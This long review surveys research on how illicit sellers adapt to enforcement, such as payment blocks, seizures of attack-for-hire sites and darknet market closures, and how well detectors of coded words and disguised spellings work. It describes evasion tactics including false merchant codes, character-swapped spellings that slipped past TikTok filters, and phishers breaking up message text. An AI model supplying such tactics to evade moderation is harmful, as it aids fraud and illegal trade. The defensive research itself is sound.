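The merchant account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days in all but a few cases. Accounts that disappeared for other reasons provide a comparison. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same network.

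| Next order | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. But pharmacies that received a complaint were no more likely to lose card payments altogether than pharmacies whose accounts had closed for other reasons. Software sellers that received a complaint were about twice as likely to lose card payments as those whose accounts had closed for other reasons, although that figure is based on only 16 accounts.

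Sellers' messages to each other are the better evidence that the software trade collapsed. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's term for cut-price software, and a week later someone posted that every network had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the collapse to a software manufacturer that pursued every network and each new account the networks opened, so that banks had no reason to take them on. However, one of the four banks that had handled most of these payments failed in the same month for unrelated reasons, which must have added to the disruption.

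### How sellers adapted to payment blocks

The surviving sellers had to tell customers from investigators, which is the identification problem in reverse. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded a scan of an identity document or prescription. They lost sales as a result, and one advertiser complained that customers were completing only about 10% of their orders. Other sellers accepted only existing customers, although an earlier study had found that repeat orders made up just 30% of sales.

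Two networks selling counterfeit software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell those of other companies. This worked because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it.

Sellers also disguised their payments. Each card transaction carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy transactions had the correct code. After Visa classed pharmacies as high-risk, almost half of the transactions over eight months had a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months closer to 70% did. A false business code works like a coded word, but it deceives a bank. It was also riskier than using the correct code, because a bank could close a miscoded account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

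Test purchases also became harder. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment companies that specialised in counterfeiters, screened out suspected investigators and shared blacklists of them with each other. The measure that made banks scarce thus came to depend on whether undercover buyers could get past the sellers' filters.

vDOS sold attacks that knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Researchers posed as buyers to find the PayPal accounts that vDOS and similar services used, and PayPal seized them. vDOS's records later leaked, giving a rare view of how customers respond to a payment block. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, uses the records to compare the service's business before and after PayPal acted. According to PYMNTS, monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 in the month before the seizures and had fallen to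 just over $20,000 by the last full month on record.

Of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal, 11% switched to Bitcoin, a low rate of displacement given that they needed only to learn a new way to pay. The records cover only vDOS, though, so they can't show whether the other 89% gave up or went to a competitor that still took PayPal. vDOS probably remained profitable until the police arrested its operators in 2016.

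Payment blocks also affect lawful businesses. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that payment companies have cut off sites that discuss sexual fetishes, which is legal in the United States, while unregulated pharmacies still get card payments by lying about what they sell. Wrongly blocking a merchant account can do more harm than wrongly blocking a post, because a business can lose its income rather than some readers.

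### Attack-for-hire services

Police have closed services like vDOS several times. Researchers can measure the results unusually well because many attacks bounce traffic off other people's badly configured computers. Researchers run decoys that look like these computers and record attempts to use them in attacks.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number and matched them to events. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to four sources of data to study a larger police operation that began in December 2022. Multiplying the size of each fall by its length gives a rough measure of the attacks prevented.

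| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent in weeks of normal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its section for these services, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police close the largest service, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks | At most 2.4 |
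| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

Collier and colleagues chose the periods after seeing when attacks fell, so some of the matches may be coincidences. The 13 weeks after the forum closed its section also include an international operation in which police arrested 34 people, many of them customers. But differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the April 2018 closure, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the closure.

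The forum's closure had the longest effect in the table. It removed the place where customers compared services and sellers advertised them, although it took no service offline. Closing one service, even the largest, left customers with others to choose from. They had fewer alternatives after the December 2018 seizures because two of the three largest services had closed. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same seizures in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and saw one service quickly resume under a new web address.

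Services can recover quickly from losing their web addresses. In the 2022 operation, police seized the addresses of 48 services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within 19 hours, and most used nearly the same name as before. All 11 services that police seized in May 2023 also came back.

Customers were much harder to replace. The revived sites from the first round drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so most of the business must have gone to other services or other methods of attack. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks such sites reported, survived both rounds. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites went to only one of them, so most customers may not have known at first where else to look.

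Even the six-week estimate may be too high. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the four data sources showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the fall after December 2022 as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

The operation also tried to undermine customers' trust in attack-for-hire sites. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake ones and showed a warning to customers who registered. The fake sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but after the agency revealed them in March 2023, forum users warned each other to avoid attack-for-hire sites altogether. Several operators left the trade, and one called the income "risky and unsustainable". These comments suggest the operation frightened people, although attack numbers had already recovered.

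A cheaper measure had worked better on new customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought search advertisements that told British users looking for these services that attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets grew faster than before, and growth in Britain resumed after the campaign ended. The American trend provides a comparison group, which the seizures lacked. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

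### Darknet markets and reputations

A darknet market holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive and keeps the reviews that buyers use to judge which sellers are honest. Closing one should therefore disrupt trade more than seizing a web address alone.

Market shutdowns hurt the trade, but seldom for long. Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin (2015) tracked 16 markets over more than two years, a period that included the FBI's closure of Silk Road in 2013, and found that total sales recovered after both police action and frauds by market operators. In November 2014, police closed many more markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets*, found that the number of active dealers fell for around two months, that purchases fell by less, and that the operation had no lasting effect on the trade.

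*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* compares Onymous with a closure that did not involve the police, using almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets taken between October 2013 and November 2015. The number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after the largest market, Evolution, shut down in 2015 when its operators disappeared with their customers' money. The comparison is rough because the markets differed in size, but it suggests that much of the drop in sellers comes from losing a big market, whoever closes it.

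When a market closes, its buyers and sellers tend to move to one of the largest that remain. In 2017 the police exploited this habit in Operation Bayonet, which van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) describe in *Lost in the Dream*. The Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a large market, and kept it running. The FBI then closed AlphaBay, and its users moved to Hansa, where the police could watch them. Some weeks later the Dutch police closed Hansa and revealed what they had done.

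The researchers studied sellers who then moved to a third site, Dream Market, and could recognise many of them by username or by PGP key, a cryptographic key that a seller can use to prove that two accounts belong to the same person. TNW (2017) reported that 54% of the migrating sellers had changed neither. These sellers were afraid of losing customers who recognised them. After the police announced the operation, many more sellers arrived with no visible history.

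A seller who starts again under a new name gives up every good review attached to the old one. Bayonet therefore made sellers choose between keeping their reputation and hiding from the police, while ordinary closures had let them do both. But an account with no history may belong to a returning seller or a newcomer, so nobody can say exactly how many sellers gave up their names. The news report also appeared within weeks of the operation, too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

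By 2025 sellers had made their reputations easier to move. *An archetypal drug market*, by GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime, reports that sellers reappeared on forums within hours after police shut down Archetyp in June of that year. It describes signed messages that linked a seller's new account to the old one. Archetyp had encouraged newcomers to bring their reputations this way. The recovery was faster and larger than after earlier closures. A signature shows only that the new account's owner has the old key, and that owner could be a police officer who seized it. Sellers and buyers seem to have accepted that risk again eight years after Bayonet.

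Publicity about punishment can even increase a market's sales. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard in which drug sales rose after a heavily reported sentence. Attack-for-hire customers, many of them young people who thought the service was legal, seem easier to frighten than people who know they are buying illegal drugs.

### Backpage and FOSTA

In April 2018 the FBI seized Backpage, then the leading American site for escort advertisements. Within a week the United States enacted FOSTA, a law that made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The law also removed some of websites' protection against lawsuits and state prosecutions over what their users posted. Because the two measures came so close together, their effects are very hard to separate.

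The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in 2021. Prosecutors had used the new offence only once, partly because they were already succeeding with older laws. Some advertisers had scattered across many sites, including some whose operators had moved abroad, while other advertisers had turned to social media, dating and messaging apps. Investigators found it harder to gather evidence because Backpage had answered their legal requests and foreign sites often did not.

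The review tracked where the advertisements went and how well the police could follow them. It did not measure whether trafficking had fallen, so it doesn't show whether the law helped victims. It does show that closing a site investigators can search removes a source of evidence, and that the operator of the next site may be less cooperative. The studies of drug markets mostly leave out this drawback.

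FOSTA also differs from a seizure in its effect on lawful websites. A company that fears prosecution can protect itself by removing a whole category of posts. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, closed its American personals section in March 2018, before the bill became law. The number of prosecutions therefore understates the law's effect, because the threat of prosecution affected many more websites than enforcement did, including some with no connection to trafficking.

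### Private channels and the Telegram markets

Sellers who lose a public site often move to private messages. In 2019 Bakken and Jakob Demant published interviews with Nordic drug sellers who used social media that help explain why. Open groups bring more buyers but expose the seller to the police and to strangers. Private channels on encrypted apps feel safer, but sellers reach fewer people there and rely more on existing contacts and recommendations. A crackdown on open groups therefore changes the balance between two methods that sellers already know. Many can use both, finding customers in public and completing the sale in private.

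The attack-for-hire trade moved the same way. After the hacking forum closed its section in 2016, someone set up a replacement forum within a few months, but it attracted fewer than 800 members. Most services ended up advertising in their own Telegram and Discord channels. Customers who joined a channel could learn a service's new web address soon after police seized the old one. But newcomers no longer had a central place to compare services, which may have kept some people out.

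Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee were large, public Chinese-language markets on the messaging app Telegram, where merchants sold money laundering, stolen data and other services to online scammers. Like the darknet markets, they held the buyer's payment until the merchant delivered. In May 2025 Telegram removed thousands of their channels and accounts, and Huione Guarantee announced that it was closing.

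Much of the trade reappeared within weeks. The blockchain-analysis company Elliptic found a surge in business at Tudou Guarantee, a rival Telegram market in which Huione had bought a stake, and Xinbi rebuilt its own channels. Telegram's removal of channels had nearly closed an entire market but left an almost perfect substitute on the same app. Replacement channels were free, the merchants still had their contacts and cryptocurrency, and a familiar firm was ready to guarantee the deals.

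### What each measure made scarce

The share of time a seller is out of business depends on how long the missing resource takes to replace and how often it is removed again. The two rounds of attack-for-hire seizures were 142 days apart, and the services that came back after the second typically took 42 hours to do so. At that rate, seizures would keep such a service offline just over 1% of the time. If a brand owner instead got each merchant account closed after 30 days and the seller needed three weeks to find another bank, the seller would be unable to take card payments about 41% of the time and would also have revenue withheld.

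| Measure | What became scarce | How sellers replaced it | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to card networks | Willing banks | New banks, false business codes | Software trade collapsed; most pharmacies continued |
| PayPal's action against vDOS | An easy way to pay | Bitcoin, which few customers adopted | Until the records ended |
| Seizing web addresses | Websites, and customers who could find them | New addresses within days | Six to ten weeks at most |
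| Closing darknet markets | A shared market and its reviews | Other markets, signed messages | About two months after Onymous |
| Running Hansa in secret | Safe use of an old reputation | New names, at the cost of old reviews | Unknown |
| Closing Backpage, with FOSTA | A large domestic audience | Foreign sites, social media | Advertisers still scattered in 2021 |
| Removing Telegram markets | Channels | A rival market on the same app | Weeks |

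Replacement time explains much of this pattern but not all of it. A new web address took hours to set up, but attacks stayed down for weeks because customers were slower to return than the website. Payment blocks worked best where customers had to change their habits too. Most of vDOS's PayPal customers never switched to Bitcoin. Blocking the cards of darknet drug buyers would have achieved little, because they already paid in cryptocurrency.

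Persistence also mattered, but only when the resource was hard to replace. The software manufacturer succeeded by pursuing every new account. The police also carried out a second round of attack-for-hire seizures, but they targeted the same easily replaced resource, and the operators had learned to replace it faster.

Guerette and Bowers found that measures against street crime prevent more of it than they displace. That holds for vDOS's customers, if most of them did give up, but not for total attacks, which returned to their old level or higher after the 2022 seizures. The fifth prediction implies roughly this difference, since a customer who knows of another working service has a close substitute. Someone who sells access to unfiltered AI models also needs payments, hosting and customers, and so is exposed to the same measures.

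## Experiments on detecting coded words as they change

A coded word is even easier to replace than a web address, so a list of known codes is always somewhat out of date. Since 2018, researchers have built several detectors that learn codes from posts. The published scores measure fairly well how these detectors perform on old posts, but are much less useful for predicting how they would perform on future ones.

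### Comparing criminal and ordinary text

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves’ Cant*, started from the observation that a word with a hidden meaning appears among unusual neighbours. The name of a snack usually occurs near words about eating, but on a drug forum it may occur near words about potency. Their software, Cantreader, looks for such differences in four steps:

1. Collect posts from criminal forums, posts from an ordinary forum and articles from a reference work such as Wikipedia.
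2. For each word, compute a list of numbers that summarises the words usually found around it in each collection.
3. Compare the criminal and ordinary versions. If they differ a lot, the word may have a hidden meaning.
4. Compare the ordinary and reference versions. If these differ a lot too, drop the word, because its meaning varies even in innocent use.

Cantreader flagged one snack word that dealers used for marijuana because the similarity was 0.256 in the third step and 0.474 in the fourth. A second program then estimated what kind of thing the word stood for and gave marijuana a probability of 93%.

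The researchers ran Cantreader on 375,993 discussion threads from four criminal forums, dated 2008 to 2016. It flagged 3,462 terms as coded, 2,491 of them previously unknown, with a precision of 91% and a recall of more than 77%. About 28 new drug terms appeared each month, or 340 a year. Some of these may have been old slang that reached the forums only as the forums grew.

Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce these results, even after contacting Cantreader's developers several times, and found that its output depended heavily on the settings. When they ran it on drug discussions from Reddit, none of its top 20 candidates and only 10 of its top 100 were on an official list of drug slang. In a later test, Cantreader often flagged ordinary typing errors as codes, because a rare misspelling looks like a word used only on the criminal forum.

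### Filling a gap in a sentence

Zhu and colleagues' own detector needs only one collection of posts and a list of plain names. Suppose a school's message board bans talk of chocolate and fudge, and pupils start calling chocolate "gravel". The detector would work like this:

1. Find every post that contains a banned name and hide the name, as in "I melted a bar of ___ for the cake".
2. Have a language model that has been trained further on the board's posts guess the hidden word. Discard the sentence unless a banned name is among the top five guesses. "Where can I find ___?" would probably fail, because almost anything fits.
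3. For each word *c* in the model's vocabulary, add up the probabilities *h* that the model gives it in the remaining sentences *m*, so that its score is *w*(*c*) = Σ *h*(*c*, *m*). Rank the words by score.

With invented probabilities for three candidates, the ranking might look like this.

| Sentence | "gravel" | "biscuits" | "homework" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I melted a bar of ___ for the cake | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
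| She ate so much ___ that she felt sick | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| He hid his ___ from the teacher | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

"Gravel" ranks first, but "biscuits", which is not a coded word, is close behind. The real detector made the same kind of mistake, listing "alcohol" and "cigarettes" among its drug terms.

To find out what "gravel" means, the software collects every post containing the word and blanks the word out. One classifier discards the posts that seem to be about driveways. Another, trained on sentences where the hidden name is known, predicts which banned name belongs in each remaining blank. If it predicts chocolate in 70 sentences out of 100 and fudge in 30, chocolate is the best guess.

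Zhu and colleagues tested both stages on three subjects. The drug posts came from 46 Reddit forums and covered February 2008 to December 2017.

| Subject | Correct codes in top 10 | Correct codes in top 100 | First guess at meaning correct | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 40% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Sex | 70% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

A moderator could use the detector's output as a list of words to investigate, but not to ban. The detector did much worse on hate speech, probably because people use slurs loosely and interchangeably, whereas a drug code usually has one meaning.

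The scores for drugs are somewhat too low because the DEA list of drug slang used as the answer key was incomplete. The researchers examined ten of the supposed mistakes and concluded that only five were wrong. Yuan and colleagues cite complaints that the DEA's terms are decades out of date. Operators want a detector to find new codes, but one scored against an old list loses points when it does.

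It is also unclear whether the people in these forums were hiding from a filter. Zhu and colleagues note that the codes may have been their everyday words, and that someone who always used a drug's formal name might have looked like an undercover police officer. They expected their detector to resist evasion moderately well, because an evader would have to change the whole sentence and might make it too hard for readers to understand, but they had no data to test this.

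### Phrases and one-off terms

The 2021 detector considers only single words, so a seller could get past it with a two-word code. *Euphemistic Phrase Detection by Masked Language Model* (Zhu and Bhat, 2021) extends the method to phrases. The software extracts common phrases from the posts, keeps the 1,000 whose use most resembles that of known drug names, and ranks them with a language model that can fill gaps longer than one word. On the same Reddit posts, three of the top ten phrases and 11 of the top 50 were on the official list. Some of the others were real drug terms missing from the list.

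A code that someone invents for a single conversation is harder to find because the software has few examples to learn from. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first had difficulty obtaining such codes, so in *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* they simulated them with 22 known drug terms from the DEA's list. They kept 20 sentences for each term and deleted all other sentences containing those terms from the forum posts. They then mixed the 440 sentences back into a collection of about 90 million words and word fragments.

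Their detector first discards most harmless sentences. The researchers then train a language model to fill gaps in the rest, hiding half the words so that the model relies more on context. They then remove sentences that seem irrelevant and repeat the training.

They report a 76-fold improvement in precision over the previous best detector, by Zhu and colleagues, when each detector considers its top 20 guesses for a gap.

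| Detector | Precision | Flags per correct one | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.06 per thousand | About 16,700 | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 4.61 per thousand | About 217 | 53% |

The new detector does improve on the older one, but the older one's scores were close to zero. If the recall figures refer to all 440 targets, the new detector found about 230 of them and raised about 50,000 flags, so a moderator would have to read more than 200 harmless passages for each correct one. The comparison also disadvantages the older detector, because Zhu and colleagues designed it to rank words across a whole collection rather than to spot a single use.

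The 22 terms were established slang that the researchers treated as new after deleting most of their uses. The terms had probably appeared in the language model's original training data. The surrounding sentences also came from the same forums as the training posts, so a detector trained on how those forums discussed drugs had an advantage it might lose when the discussion changed.

### Judging the context instead of the word

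A word list treats every use of "gravel" alike, whether it means a drug or small stones. To address this, *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang et al., 2025) presents JEDIS, a detector that decides whether a word refers to a drug in a particular sentence.

JEDIS learns from 46 unambiguous drug names and needs no sentences labelled by hand. The software finds sentences containing those names, hides the names, and treats the gaps as examples of drug references. It also hides other nouns, both in those sentences and elsewhere, as examples of harmless words. A classifier trained on these gaps is never given the hidden word, so it has to learn from the context. A second classifier is given the word but contributes at most a tenth of the final score.

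To test JEDIS, two specialists from a cybersecurity company labelled 1,000 sentences from the Reddit drug forums and 1,000 from the forum of the darknet market Silk Road. None of the sentences contained any of the 46 names. The table gives the Reddit result first, then the Silk Road result.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantreader | 78%, 72% | 19%, 23% | 0.30, 0.35 |
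| Zhu and colleagues | 59%, 50% | 26%, 41% | 0.36, 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model | 43%, 39% | 79%, 79% | 0.56, 0.52 |
| JEDIS | 67%, 58% | 62%, 69% | 0.64, 0.63 |

The two older detectors produce lists of words, and most drug references in this test used words not on their lists. Zhu and colleagues' method is also limited because its language model can propose only words in a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary lacked even some common medicines, so the method would miss a newly coined spelling. Cantreader's precision was much better than in Zhu and colleagues' test, probably because every appearance of a common word it had identified correctly now counted.

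On an ordinary website, a much larger share of JEDIS's flags would be wrong than these figures suggest. Nearly 10% of the nouns in the Reddit test referred to drugs, and JEDIS wrongly flagged about 3.4% of the rest. If only one noun in a thousand referred to a drug and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate might well be lower away from drug forums, where fewer innocent sentences resemble drug talk, but it would have to be far lower for most flags to be correct.

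Some sentences also provide too little context. In "Oh boy do I love ___", the missing word could be "ketamine" or "Fridays". When Song and colleagues trained JEDIS only on sentences with clear contexts, its precision on Reddit rose to 79% but its recall fell to 28%. Having JEDIS read the neighbouring sentences also raised its precision and lowered its recall. Any detector of this type would probably have more trouble catching a seller who writes little around a code or puts the details in a picture.

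Another experiment gives a rough idea of how well JEDIS works on unfamiliar text. When trained on the Silk Road forum and tested on Reddit, it had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.64 when the training text also came from Reddit. In the other direction, the drop was also modest, from 0.63 to 0.56. The Silk Road posts end in October 2013 and the Reddit posts continue until December 2017, so the first test included some later text. But it also included earlier text, and all of it came from a different website, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of changing forums.

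### Adding pictures and sound

Some codes look or sound like the thing they stand for. Hu, Li and colleagues used this in *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) to improve the matching stage of Zhu and colleagues' method, the stage that works out what a code means after someone has found it. They gave their model the sentence, a few pictures of the word's literal meaning, and a computer-generated recording of its pronunciation. For sexual terms, they used only text and sound.

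| First guess at meaning correct | Drugs | Weapons | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, text only | 20% | 33% | 32% |
| Newer language model, text only | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Hu and colleagues, with pictures or sound | 32% | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model | 33% | 17% | 42% |

About a third of the gain over Zhu and colleagues came from using a newer language model, and the rest from pictures and sound. The pictures came from Google, Wikipedia and an image generator, not from the posts, so the results don't show how well the model would handle a seller who puts part of an offer in a photograph. Sellers could also undo some of the gain by choosing codes that don't resemble the product.

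### Disguised spelling

A seller can write a plain word, rather than a coded one, in a way that people can read but a filter does not recognise. For *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023) searched TikTok for several restricted terms and got no results or a referral to a support service. When they changed the spelling slightly, the same searches returned videos.

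The researchers wrote a program that disguises words by swapping letters for similar symbols, inserting punctuation or rearranging syllables. They used it to create examples in English, Spanish, French, Italian and German, and trained a model to find the disguised words and identify the type of disguise. The model's average F1 score across types, weighted by how common each type was, was 0.88.

The same program generated the disguises for both training and testing, so the score mainly shows that the model learned that program's patterns. People who disguise words in another way might evade it much more often. The model also detects only that a word is disguised, and many people, including gamers and users of algospeak, disguise innocent words. Restoring the original spelling and then running the usual filter on it would be more useful.

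Disguises are harder to reverse in Chinese, where a writer can replace a character with any of several that look or sound similar. Li, Du and colleagues (2020) write in *TextShield* that defences designed for English do not work well on Chinese text because of the language's sparseness, diversity and variation. Their system combines machine translation with a numerical representation of several kinds of information about the text. They report that it outperformed existing methods and leading commercial platforms. Several of the researchers worked at Alibaba, the Chinese online-shopping company.

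Unlike the work on coded words, *TextShield* was designed from the start to withstand text deliberately altered to fool the classifier. Its results are therefore better evidence about resistance to attack than scores on ordinary forum posts are, though a system that resists altered characters may not resist new slang.

### Large language models as moderators

A large language model can already recognize a lot of slang, and an operator can give it a written policy instead of thousands of labelled examples. In Song and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini, given detailed instructions, found more drug references than any other detector, including JEDIS, but most of the words it flagged were harmless. That error rate might be acceptable in the first of two checks, but not in a filter that deletes posts automatically.

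In *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026) trained two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, to classify text from sites on Tor, the network that hosts darknet markets. They compared these models with older methods, including a simple classifier (a support vector machine) that used weighted word counts. The test set contained 418 texts.

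| Model | Accuracy, illicit or not | Accuracy, 40 categories | Average F1 score across the 40 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 74% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 83% | 68% | 0.54 |
| BERT, an earlier language model | 84% | 68% | 0.34 |

The support vector machine did as well as Llama on the simpler question, since a difference of one percentage point on 418 texts is about four texts. Llama did better on the rarer categories, which count as much as the common ones in the last column. A language model may therefore add little for an operator who only needs to separate suspicious listings from the rest, but it may help a lot if the operator needs to send weapons listings to one team and forged-document listings to another.

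BERT's score of 84% is misleading because the share of texts it labelled correctly, averaged across the two classes, was only 57%. A program that gave every text the same label would average 50%.

The owners of these sites also had less reason to disguise their text than someone advertising on Twitter, because a site on Tor has no outside operator filtering its pages. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that criminals keep changing their language, and say they did not test their models on such changes or on deliberate evasion. Both models are also much smaller than the leading ones, so their scores may not be the best that language models can achieve.

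### What a score on old posts can show

Of these systems, only TextShield faced people who were trying to evade it, and only one test included text newer than the training material.

| Detector | Text used in the test | Later than the training text? | Anyone adapting to the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantreader | Criminal forums, 2008–2016 | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Forum posts, mostly 2008–2018 | No | No |
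| Zhu and Bhat | The same Reddit drug posts | No | No |
| Li and colleagues, one-off terms | Reddit posts with known terms hidden | No | No |
| JEDIS | Reddit, 2008–2017, and Silk Road, 2011–2013 | Partly, when trained on Silk Road and tested on Reddit | No |
| Hu and colleagues | The same posts as Zhu and colleagues | No | No |
| Huertas-García and colleagues | Words disguised by a program | No | No |
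| Tran and colleagues | A random sample of the Tor texts | No | No |

A poor score is still informative, because a detector that misses established slang in old posts is unlikely to catch sellers who watch which of their posts disappear. A good score is much weaker evidence that the detector would catch them, because it was tested only on the same people and habits it learned from.

The detectors would also become outdated in different ways. An operator can rerun Cantreader or Zhu and colleagues' method on recent posts, but neither can find a new code until it appears fairly often, and by then it may have served its purpose. JEDIS can catch a code the first time someone uses it, provided the rest of the sentence still resembles talk about drugs, which would give sellers a reason to change their sentences as well as their words. Li and colleagues' experiment covers the case in which only the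 word changes.

The existing data would support a better test. The Reddit drug posts are dated and cover almost ten years, so researchers could train a detector on posts up to the end of 2014 and score it on each later month, with and without retraining, as others have done with jailbreak detectors. That would measure drift, but not how people adapt to a detector, because the posters had never encountered it.

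To measure adaptation, researchers could ask volunteers to advertise something harmless, show them immediately which advertisements the detector blocks, and let them try again. A second group would read the advertisements that got through and say what was for sale. Their answers would show which disguises had become too obscure for readers to understand.

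## What platform operators report about long-running defences

Platform operators see how people respond to a detector, which outside researchers rarely do. Facebook staff have described two systems that ran while people were trying to evade them. The staff had better data than any outsider, but nobody outside the company can check their figures, and a company has little reason to publish a failure.

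### The Facebook Immune System

*Facebook Immune System*, a paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the software that protected Facebook in 2011. It checked 25 billion actions a day, including messages and friend requests. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, a team of 30 people oversaw it. The paper divides an attack into four phases, which repeat for as long as the attacker finds it worthwhile.

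| Phase | Situation | How Facebook tried to change its length |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Nobody has noticed the attack | Shorten it with user reports and software that looks for unusual patterns |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response | Shorten it by making new rules quick to write and deploy |
| Defence | The attack no longer works, but the attacker doesn't know | Lengthen it by hiding the block |
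| Mutate | The attacker knows and is looking for a way around | Lengthen it by relying on features that are expensive to change |

Suppose the phases last 8, 4, 4 and 8 hours. The attack then works for 12 hours out of every 24. If Facebook halves the first two phases, it works for 6 hours out of 18, or a third of the time. Doubling the last two also reduces the share to a third, and doing both reduces it to a fifth.

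One of the paper's examples is phishing, or tricking people into revealing their passwords. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts, and Facebook filtered them by their text. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded by using spam reports, the senders' internet addresses and the odd formatting, which had become a sign of phishing. To get past the address checks, the phishers needed networks of hijacked computers around the world. Facebook defeated that attack, but similar ones kept coming. Phishers also learned to disguise their location when logging in to stolen accounts, so even a feature that is hard to change may not stay reliable for long.

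Stein and colleagues cared more about speed than accuracy. They preferred to respond today with a 2% false positive rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than to respond tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it would affect 100,000. If the rates apply to the users affected, responding today causes 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. The argument depends on how fast an attack grows. In one phishing campaign, each stolen account helped the attackers steal more, and the number of messages grew rapidly until Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour. An operator has less reason to hurry when an advertisement reaches about the same number of people each day.

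Facebook hid its blocks in a way similar to the hidden bans discussed earlier. A suspected phisher could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not. The paper does not report how often Facebook blocked innocent people this way.

A chatbot company can't easily do the same, because the user reads the answer immediately. It could give a deliberately useless answer, but this would also mislead people the filter had wrongly flagged. Anthropic instead tells users when it sends a Fable 5 request to a weaker model. Companies can more easily hide which past requests led to a ban.

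The engineers wrote that they believed the system had helped make Facebook "the safest place on the Internet", which is an opinion rather than a measurement. Their description of how attackers got past their defences is more convincing, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate that.

### Simple tricks in real phishing pages

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics. Much academic research on evasion assumes instead that attackers calculate a disguise using gradients, which measure how a classifier's score responds to small changes in its input.

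For one of their case studies, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. As with the Roblox images, the people who made these pages may not have intended to confuse the detector. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found techniques that had been known for decades, which fits the prediction that evaders use the easiest trick that works.

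However, the pages came from the detector's uncertain range, so the sample may have missed the best disguises. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind. It compares each page with the websites of well-known brands and calculates a confidence score that the page is an imitation. It blocks pages with high scores, lets through those with low scores, and sends the rest to human analysts, whose decisions help to train later versions. A page disguised well enough to get a low score would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no attack that used gradients, but they acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers never use them.

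They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of attempts alone is therefore a poor measure of the work an evasion takes, because some people think longer before each try.

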